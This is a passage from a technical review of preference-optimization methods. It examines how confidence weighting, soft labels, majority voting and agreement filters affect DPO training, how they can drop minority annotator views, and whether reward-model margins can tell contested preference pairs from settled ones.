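The short answer beats both of the others, but the model ranks the first long answer highest because it beats the faulty one so easily. Confidence weights multiply that lopsided comparison by 0.9 and the other two by 0.1, which makes the model more accurate about the error but less accurate about length, where preferences are divided. Here the weights work against a narrow majority.

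In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove how large such effects can be for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, yet IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on which responses are compared. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of comparisons doesn't change the order, but comparing highly ranked responses more often can still widen the gaps between them. The paper varies how often each response appears, which isn't quite the same as weighting pairs, but both change how much each comparison counts.

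Weights can also correct an imbalance. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-copies of a response can distort the scores of a standard reward model when annotators differ. The paper's remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This weight reflects how much new information a response adds, regardless of whether people agree about it.

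### Votes, winners and soft labels

So far, every vote has entered training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that many prominent systems instead reduce the votes to a majority label and treat the disagreement as noise. Confidence weighting is better justified there because it restores some of the information that the majority label loses.

For the warning example, the table gives each topic's push on the shared margin at the start of training, when d = 0, and the probability at which the pushes balance. A positive push is towards warnings.

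| Label | Weight | Push from medicine pairs | Push from climbing pairs | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, or a soft label | Equal | 0.40 | −0.10 | 65% |
| All votes, or a soft label | Confidence | 0.32 | −0.02 | 80% |
| Majority winner only | Equal | 0.50 | −0.50 | 50% |
| Majority winner only | Confidence | 0.40 | −0.10 | 80% |

With majority labels and equal weights, a 60–40 vote counts as much as a 90–10 vote. Confidence weights fix this at first, so training starts exactly as it would with all the votes, but it then continues past 65% to 80%. When the data already includes all the votes, confidence weights count the disagreement twice. Opposing votes cancel most of the climbing pairs' effect on training, and the weight cuts what remains to a fifth.

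A single pair with its own margin shows where the two approaches part. Let q be the estimated share of people who prefer the winner. The slope of the loss is −(2q − 1)(1 − σ(d)) for a weighted winner-only label and σ(d) − q for a soft label. CW-PO is a case of the former, with q taken from its small model. For q = 0.7, the resulting upward pushes on the margin are:

| Margin d | Weighted winner | Soft label |
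|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.25 |

Training on a soft label of 0.7 moves the margin toward logit(0.7), about 0.85, and lowers it if it goes higher. With a weighted hard label, training keeps raising the margin, though the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

The difference between confidence weighting and soft labels matters most for evenly split pairs. At q = 0.5, the confidence weight is zero, so the pair has no influence. A soft label still pulls the margin towards zero, with a gradient of magnitude 0.45 if other pairs have driven the margin to 3. Soft labels on evenly split pairs therefore limit how far the model can carry a preference over from settled pairs, and confidence weighting removes that limit.

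*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) criticises soft-label training, arguing that predicting preferences accurately and writing good responses are different goals. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, soft-label training matched the training data so closely that its most likely action was a poor one that appeared often in the data. Plain DPO favoured better actions. The paper's own method multiplies the margin inside the logistic function by 2q − 1. In the example above, its push also starts at 0.20 but is still 0.09 at a margin of 3. In experiments with language models, the method clearly beat soft-label DPO when most labels were only moderately confident.

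Those labels came from another language model, PaLM 2-L, so they recorded one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. According to the paper, it is unnecessary to balance two responses that are equally good. That is reasonable if either response would satisfy everyone, but less so if each would satisfy only half the users.

Moving the confidence signal inside the logistic function can also change the best margin for a pair on its own. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) estimate a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt, with higher values where preferences seem noisier. In one version, they subtract a target gap from the margin and divide the result by this scale. If all votes on a pair entered such a loss with no target gap, a 70–30 vote on a prompt with a scale of 2 would produce a margin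 of 1.69, equivalent to an 84% preference under standard Bradley-Terry. The formula treats disagreement as noise that hides a larger difference in quality, so for a contested pair it would turn a moderate majority into a strong one. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the scale may reflect unclear tasks, difficulty or errors in the models used to estimate it.

### Early stopping and regularization

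When a label records only which response won, training has no natural stopping point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that the logistic loss has no finite minimum when a model can classify all its training examples correctly, because larger margins always reduce it further. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as a result, the ideal model under DPO never writes B if A wins every recorded comparison with B, whatever the value of β. The penalty for drifting from the reference model therefore does not prevent this.

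Such unanimity is common in small panels. If 80% of people prefer A, four random annotators will all choose it 41% of the time, and a pair labeled by only one annotator always counts as unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy because its squared loss gives the margin a finite target. They also note that early stopping limits the problem, and that separate reward models tend to underfit, which keeps their scores finite.

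If the margin grows without limit, a weight can affect only how fast it grows. For a single pair that starts at d = 0, solving the equation for continuous training gives d + e^d = 1 + wt, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The margins for weights of 1 and 0.4 are then:

| Training time t | Weight 1 | Weight 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.31 | 0.60 |
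| 1,000 | 6.90 | 5.98 | 0.87 |

Early on, the margins are nearly proportional to the weights. Later, the difference between the two margins levels off at about 0.92 while both keep growing, so the weight matters less and less.

Experiments with neural networks show the same pattern. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. This remained true when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the networks could memorise the wrong labels.

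L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters and so keeps margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward for practitioners, because a weight's effect then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, any bounded positive weights lead to the same final boundary between the classes, though the weights affect how quickly training reaches it. If the examples cannot all be classified correctly, the weights help determine the final solution, much as in the climbing example. Preference data can fall into either case, because a large model can memorise one label for each pair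 but cannot fit opposing votes on the same pair.

In practice, training approaches the final boundary very slowly. Xu and colleagues' bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Afzali and colleagues used five passes for CW-PO. Preference training is probably short enough for confidence weights to retain much of their effect, although the image and paraphrase experiments did not test preference pairs.

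Filtering is likely to have a more lasting effect than weighting. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the networks favoured the other class even after long training, and weighting the remaining examples more heavily did not correct the imbalance. A developer who discards contested pairs can't count on longer training to undo the effect.

Whether weights keep their influence also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) attributes the fading to the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as margins grow. With a loss that falls more slowly, weights kept their influence even in linear models with far more parameters than examples. In neural networks, this change raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over a weighted standard loss. The slower-falling loss was meant to help underrepresented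 groups of examples, but it would also make the effect of a badly chosen confidence weight last longer.

Training length also complicates comparisons between weighted and unweighted models. CW-PO's weights lie between 0 and 1, and its formula doesn't rescale them to an average of 1. Unless the optimizer compensates, the weighted model takes smaller steps and ends up with smaller margins after the same five passes. Some of its advantage over equal weights could therefore come from the smaller steps rather than from favouring the right pairs. Rescaling the weights and comparing the models at several points in training would separate the two explanations.

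### How confidence weights combine with DPO's own

DPO already weights each pair by 1 − σ(d), which favours pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found this factor important because a simpler method without it could cause the language model to degenerate. A confidence weight multiplies this factor.

The two factors conflict on pairs the model has already learned. Suppose a reward model gives one pair a margin of 3 and another a margin of 0.85, so that their CW-PO weights are 0.91 and 0.40. At the start of DPO, both implicit margins are zero and the pushes are 0.45 and 0.20. If the implicit margins later match the reward model's, the pushes are 0.04 and 0.12, so the pair with the smaller weight now has more influence.

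Weighting pairs by their current implicit margin, to keep confident pairs the most influential, fails at the start of training. Every margin is then zero, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The filters used by Lin and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues avoid this by taking implicit margins from a model that has already had some preference training.

Both factors are large when the reward model is confident and the language model disagrees. If training on other pairs has led the language model to rank the first pair backwards by 3, the push on that pair is 0.91 × 0.95, or 0.86, nearly twice its initial value. This quickly corrects the language model if the reward model is right. But if the reward model's large margin comes from a bias, such as favoring long answers, the strongest updates go to the pairs where the language model does not yet show that bias.

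## Does favouring agreement among annotators silence the minority?

Agreement among annotators usually matters before any confidence weighting begins, when developers turn several votes into one label and decide which pairs to keep.

Wang and colleagues did both when they built HelpSteer3-Preference. They collected three to five votes on each pair, using a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept only the three closest votes and excluded the pair if these differed by more than two points. Otherwise, the label was the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the public release, but Wang and colleagues did not train reward models on them. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset used a similar filtering and averaging procedure.

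Together, these steps leave only pairs on which all three remaining votes favour the same response. Opposing votes can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any three votes that mix these two values average either −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero.

The rule itself can produce this unanimity. If five annotators vote −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2, it drops the two dissenting votes, and the pair enters training as a clear win for the first response. If only three annotators vote, and they choose −2, −2 and 2, it drops the pair. Measured agreement rises in either case, and in HelpSteer2-Preference cleaning raised it from 0.489 to 0.878. High agreement in a published dataset is therefore partly a result of the cleaning, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for their own data.

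### What small panels do to a consistent minority

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer cautious answers and 20% prefer blunt ones across thousands of similar pairs. Each pair goes to three or five annotators drawn at random. The table shows the share of the total training weight that favours the blunt answer. When pairs are weighted by agreement, each pair's weight is the winning margin divided by the number of votes, so a 3–0 vote gets 1 and a 2–1 vote gets a third.

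| What enters training | Three annotators per pair | Five annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, equal weight | 20% | 20% |
| All votes, weighted by agreement | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| Majority label, equal weight | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Majority label, weighted by agreement | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 1.5% | 0.1% |

A model that learns a single general preference for caution from these pairs would match the shares in the table. Majority labels halve the minority's influence, and confidence weights roughly halve it again. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes almost all of it. If every annotator states the same strength of preference, the HelpSteer3-Preference rule has the same effect as the last row of the table with three annotators, and the same effect as the plain majority label with five.

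The weights cancelled out for a single pair with its own margin, but they matter here because what the model learns from one pair carries over to others. Pairs whose annotators happened to include no dissenters get the most weight.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for favouring agreement. If the dissenting 20% of votes are lapses of attention rather than a preference for bluntness, the filter cuts the error rate from 20% to 1.5%. Whether it removes mistakes or a minority preference depends on why annotators dissent, which can't be determined from the votes.

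### Collapse onto the majority answer

A minority's preference can nearly disappear from a model's output even when all votes count equally. If the score difference matches a 60–40 vote, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that used to write the two responses equally often would then write the majority's choice 98% of the time, compared with 60% when β = 1.

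Researchers call the extreme case preference collapse. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to fitting a single reward model to everyone's preferences, and cites 2024 work on it by Xiao and colleagues. So at a small β, a developer who gives every vote equal weight may still end up with a model that almost never writes the minority's answer. Confidence weights can do further damage mainly when they change which response wins, as in the safety warnings example, or when β is large enough for the model's answers to reflect vote shares.

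Current models offer less variety than people want. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 leading language models, and found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses. This is consistent with preference collapse, but similar pretraining data could produce the same pattern, and the comparison did not test confidence weighting. The paper also concludes that the usual ways of collecting preferences miss much of this diversity because the responses on offer are too alike. Reweighting the preference pairs does not help with this, since annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown.

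### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when developers favour agreement among annotators. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. About three people rated each of the 1,761 items, which consisted of a prompt and one response.

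Ali and colleagues then turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and used each version to train seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score after training. The last column is calculated from the totals in the paper, which does not report how many preference pairs each version produced.

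| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Ratings available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average per item, rounded | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Most common rating per item | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| First rater only | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only items with full consensus | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as keeping only the items on which raters agreed, but this might be because the consensus version had far less data. Raters differed on 85.3% of items, since even "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as disagreement, so only about one item in seven was left. The experiment had no control trained on a random sample of the same size, about 260 items, like the random subsets that Lin and colleagues used to test their margin filter. The version with every rating also has an advantage over the majority vote, because it contains three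 times as many labels.

Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison, as both yield one rating per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158, a difference that is hard to blame on the amount of data. (The numbers of preference pairs may still differ somewhat, because two responses with the same rating cannot form a pair.)

In this experiment, however, Ali and colleagues picked a rating at random when none was the most common, as when two raters disagreed or three chose three different points on a five-point scale. For many items, the "majority" was therefore one person's opinion, which may be why the majority-vote version did little better than using the first rater alone. The result shows that combining all the ratings works better than picking one of them, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a real majority overrules a minority.

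Averaging may also help partly because it keeps the strength of people's judgments. In a separate test, Ali and colleagues kept every rating but reduced the scale to "agree" and "disagree". Toxicity fell by 0.198, less than with the full scale but more than with the majority vote. Keeping the number and spread of opinions therefore seems to help even without their strength, though this version again had more labels than the majority vote.

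None of these figures measures whether the models represent minorities. A dissenting rater may find a response more toxic than the majority does, or less. Someone who found a blunt joke harmless while two others called it toxic would be better represented by a model that sometimes makes such jokes, yet the experiment would count this as a failure. Ali and colleagues did not ask the outvoted raters which of the resulting models they preferred. They checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this supports only the toxicity scores.

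### Which qualities agreed comparisons teach

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) varied agreement while keeping the amount of data fixed. They took existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. From those with several annotators, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one chosen to match the spread of agreement in the original data, and one drawn at random. They trained a reward model on each set.

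Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries to see what the models had learned. The ratings included consistency, which means that a summary matches the facts in its source, and relevance, which means that it selects the important content. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model and the experts order the summaries identically, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

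| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on low-agreement data did worst on every quality. The high-agreement model tracked consistency much better than relevance, while the model trained on a range of agreement did the reverse. This makes sense, since most readers will reject a summary that gets the facts wrong but may disagree about which facts matter. Training only on agreed pairs might teach a model to avoid obvious faults without teaching it much about judging what matters.

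The random set weakens that interpretation. Gooding and Mansoor note that its spread of agreement was close to that of the range set, but its correlation with consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the range set. So the particular 2,000 comparisons in a set, or chance in training, may matter as much as the level of agreement. The evidence is stronger that both sets with a range of agreement beat the high-agreement set on coherence and relevance.

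Gooding and Mansoor also used the reward models to train a small summarization model. The range set gave the highest scores for word overlap with reference summaries, and the low-agreement set the lowest. The high-agreement reward model failed to improve two of the three overlap measures, even though it had predicted human choices well. They suspect it had learned superficial signs of quality.

Low agreement in this dataset probably reflects little disagreement about values. In one example, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries ask whether to visit new places or revisit childhood memories, and one adds a question about the best route. The label on such a pair is nearly random, so a reward model learns very little from 2,000 of them. The experiment supports giving tied pairs less influence when the label records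 only the winner, but it cannot show what a model loses when annotators disagree over values.

### Whose votes get lost

Whether an agreement filter harms a particular group depends on whether that group dissents consistently, and some groups do in safety ratings. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of raters. They assigned the raters to cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of values. In six datasets, cultural zone helped to predict ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

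Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation without adequate cultural representation would label about 10% of the items as safe even though raters from some part of the cultural map consider them unsafe. The raters judged single items, not preference pairs, and the researchers did not train models on pooled labels. But their estimate shows why a lost vote can be more serious in questions of harm than in questions of taste, since an outvoted report of a threat or an insult may be the only warning, while an outvoted preference for short answers is an inconvenience.

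Group differences in ratings also affect trained models. Men in Ali and colleagues' study had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings produced responses that were 0.035 less toxic than those of models trained on men's. A majority vote in a pool with few women would therefore tend to set a more permissive standard for toxicity. Models trained on liberal or White raters' judgments also scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black raters' judgments, respectively.

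Still, demographic labels capture only a small part of the disagreement. In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis, cultural zone and demographics each accounted for about 5% of the stable variation between raters, on average. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within each of their six groups (between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect). A dataset with a demographically balanced panel can still lose minority views, because most of the people who hold them are spread across all the groups.

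Pooling groups can also make a question look evenly divided when each group has a clear preference. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them, and 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. If annotators split between two responses in the national proportions, a weight based on the winner's lead would be 0.01, and the pair would have almost no effect on training despite the clear preference within each group.

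Scoring annotators for reliability carries a further risk, because a person's score affects every vote they cast. Developers often score annotators by how often they agree with their colleagues, then give less weight to low scorers or dismiss them. Suppose all careful annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and the same fifth of them take the minority side on the other 30%. A careful member of the majority will agree with a randomly chosen careful colleague 94% of the time, and a careful member of the minority 76% of the time. A careless member of the majority who picks the wrong response on one pair in ten will agree 85% of the time. A cut-off at 80% would keep the careless annotator and remove the entire careful minority, including their votes on the 70% of pairs where they agree with the majority.

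This example is invented, and a reliability score based on repeated questions would avoid the problem, since careful dissenters give the same answer twice. But older labelling tasks provide related evidence. Gooding and Mansoor recount that in 2012, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues tried penalising errors more heavily when the annotators had been unanimous. This is an early form of confidence weighting by agreement. According to Chua and colleagues, Prabhakaran and two other colleagues showed in 2021 that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups.

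### The argument over majority rule

A common defence of majority rule is that a model has to give some answer. If a thousand people ask the same question and all get the same response, the most popular response will please the most people. Counting every vote in training only changes how the model arrives at its answer, and it still has to give one.

Chua and colleagues question whether each prompt needs a single winning response. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on sensitive local subjects. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many of the responses as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses had majority acceptance. On a question about workplace solidarity with Gaza, for example, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against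 career obligations. A rule that keeps only the winner would discard the second response.

The 79% figure is less surprising given that participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every judgment were an independent draw with this probability, two or more responses would win majority acceptance for about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that people were generally willing to accept several responses, but it does not by itself reveal hidden groups with different outlooks. Someone who accepts two responses may still clearly prefer one of them, and a preference pair records that preference. Chua and colleagues trained no model, so they did not measure what would happen to the discarded responses.

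Their data still weakens the argument that someone must lose. In 44 of the 107 prompts, no response had more support than all the others, so choosing a single winner would have been arbitrary. Where several responses are widely acceptable, a developer can choose one that few people reject, even if it is not the most common first choice. Sometimes one response can also serve both sides. A model asked when Malaysia became independent could give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and add that Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia in 1963.

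Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of annotators find one response slightly better and 40% find it insulting, the majority picks the response that does more harm. Majority voting also ignores whether the same people lose every time. Losing one vote in five is easy to accept if the losses are spread evenly, but by the panel calculation above, a consistent minority loses nearly every vote.

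A second defence, which the summary data supports, is that agreement filters out mistakes. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers who compared the summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have given in to their colleagues, but so large a rise suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights or different readings of the task. Taking the most common choice of three annotators also raised agreement across the dataset from 72% to 77%.

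This defence works when mistakes are independent and careful people would reach the same verdict. It fails when annotators share a misconception, because more votes then make the wrong answer look more certain. It also doesn't apply to contested pairs, where the minority has made no mistake. Ali and colleagues cite a framework by Kraus and Kroll that makes a similar distinction, preserving disagreement in tasks that involve personal values. The distinction is difficult to apply because a single dataset mixes both kinds of pair without labelling them.

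One argument for weighting pairs by annotator agreement is that it restores some of the information a majority label loses about how divided the vote was. A pair with a 51–49 vote has almost no influence under this weighting, so a narrow majority cannot impose its choice through that pair.

But the model must still respond when a user asks about the subject. If the divided pairs have almost no influence, its behaviour will depend on what it learned in pretraining and what carries over from pairs where people agree. Favouring agreement can therefore override a majority as well as a minority, as in the example of safety warnings.

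## Can a reward model's margin tell a contested pair from a settled one?

Weighting by agreement requires several votes on each pair, but most preference pairs have only one, so developers often use a reward model's margin instead. This is safe only if the margin shrinks when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using every annotator's individual judgments. For HelpSteer2, they put back the disputed samples that the published dataset leaves out.

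MultiPref's annotators compared two responses directly and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was significant. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

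The number of contested pairs depends on how disagreement is defined and what annotators are asked. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of MultiPref pairs were contested when that meant only that annotators took different sides. On harmlessness, however, annotators agreed completely on 87% of pairs.

### Ten causes of divergence

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

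| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
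| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's qualities, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. A MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods, so the choice between them depends on the annotator's values.

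Errors appear in a minority of cases, which undermines the assumption that dissenting votes are mostly mistakes. But the percentages are rough, since an observed 24% in a sample of 50 pairs is compatible with a true share from 14% to 37%. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so they may have counted a difference in length as a cause when it didn't decide anyone's vote. They agreed with one another only moderately (0.68 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect).

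Some of the votes would probably change if annotators judged the same pair again. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency varied continuously, so there was no separate group of careless annotators to remove. The taxonomy can't distinguish this inconsistency from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues showed that doing so requires asking annotators the same question more than once.

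### Margins on agreed and diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For MultiPref, the table shows the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it favoured. For HelpSteer2, the last column shows the average difference between the ratings a model predicted for the two responses.

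| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 1.57 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 0.86 |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 1.22 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 1.34 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered confidence on all pairs but barely changed the difference between the two kinds. The ratings model is a partial exception, since its predictions were closer together on diverging pairs than on agreed ones, though still farther apart than on ties.

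The margins of all three models were thus better at identifying pairs people considered tied than pairs they disagreed about. This is probably because tied responses resemble each other, while responses that divide people differ in visible ways, such as in length or in whether they answer or refuse. A reward model that has learned to favour one side of such a difference will produce a large margin whether or not people agree with it.

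Chance could explain part of the result. If 80% of people preferred the winning response in every pair, most panels of four would include a dissenter, and even a perfect model would give the same margin to pairs on which the panel agreed and pairs on which it diverged.

A further test suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well models identify strongly diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For an ordinary reward model, a smaller margin counts as a higher divisiveness score.

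The ordinary Llama models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Larger models did no better. Skywork-Reward, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.494, and Nemotron, with 70 billion, scored 0.400. A score below 0.5 means diverging pairs tended to have the larger margins. Models designed to predict disagreement reached 0.648 on the same data, so the text contains some information about divergence that ordinary margins don't capture.

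AI judges have a similar problem. A language model using a standard judging prompt named a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs in MultiPref and 73.8% of diverging ones. On HelpSteer2 it did modestly better, naming a winner for 64.6% of agreed pairs and 57.3% of diverging ones. These experiments covered only external margins, so they don't show whether the implicit margins in DPO behave the same way.

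### Exclusion and false resolution

Weighting by agreement and by margin therefore treat a contested pair very differently. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks which concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other answers enthusiastically. Suppose six out of ten people prefer the enthusiastic answer, and a reward model gives it a 79.8% probability of being preferred, the average for the diverging pairs above.

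CW-PO would give this pair a weight of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for a typical agreed pair, at 78.6%. The table compares the push on each pair's margin at the start of training, assuming all ten people prefer the same response in the agreed pair.

| Treatment | Push from contested pair | Push from agreed pair | Contested as share of agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, equal weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20% |
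| All votes, weighted by agreement | 0.02 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Majority label, weighted by agreement | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Model's label, weighted by margin | 0.30 | 0.29 | 104% |

Weighting all votes by agreement nearly removes the contested pair from training, and the unanimity filter removes it completely. The harm in both cases is exclusion, because the people who voted have little or no say in how the model answers such questions. Weighting by margin instead causes false resolution, where the contested pair has as much influence as a settled one and the votes of the four people who preferred a refusal have no effect. If the reward model had favoured the refusal just as strongly, training would have pushed the model equally hard against the majority's preference.

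False resolution matters more because AI judges lean consistently in one direction, so their errors don't tend to cancel across many pairs as random errors would. On diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, as ranked by one of their own models. On the 21 that involved a choice between complying and refusing, WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. A developer who used this judge to select confident pairs would be setting a policy on refusals without deliberately choosing it.

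False resolution is also harder to notice than filtering. A developer can count the pairs that an agreement filter removes and read a sample of them, but a contested pair with one vote and a large margin looks just like a settled pair.

Training a reward model only on pairs that annotators agree on doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then has to extrapolate to contested pairs. Models trained on every label still had the problem, so keeping the contested pairs isn't enough on its own.

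A reward model can be right to assign a large margin even when annotators diverge, since errors occur in 14% to 24% of diverging pairs and the model may have corrected one. But we can't tell from the margin alone whether it has corrected a mistake or favored one side of a real disagreement.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A Bradley-Terry model describes each pair with one number, the margin, which would ideally be zero both when annotators have no preference and when they are evenly divided. Distributional reward models distinguish these cases by predicting a range of scores for each response.

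In one design by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. They treat each annotator's preference as a random draw from the distribution of score differences. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted shares of these answers to the annotators' actual answers.

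Suppose the average difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that 13% will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each response.

Their other design predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

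| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full range of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

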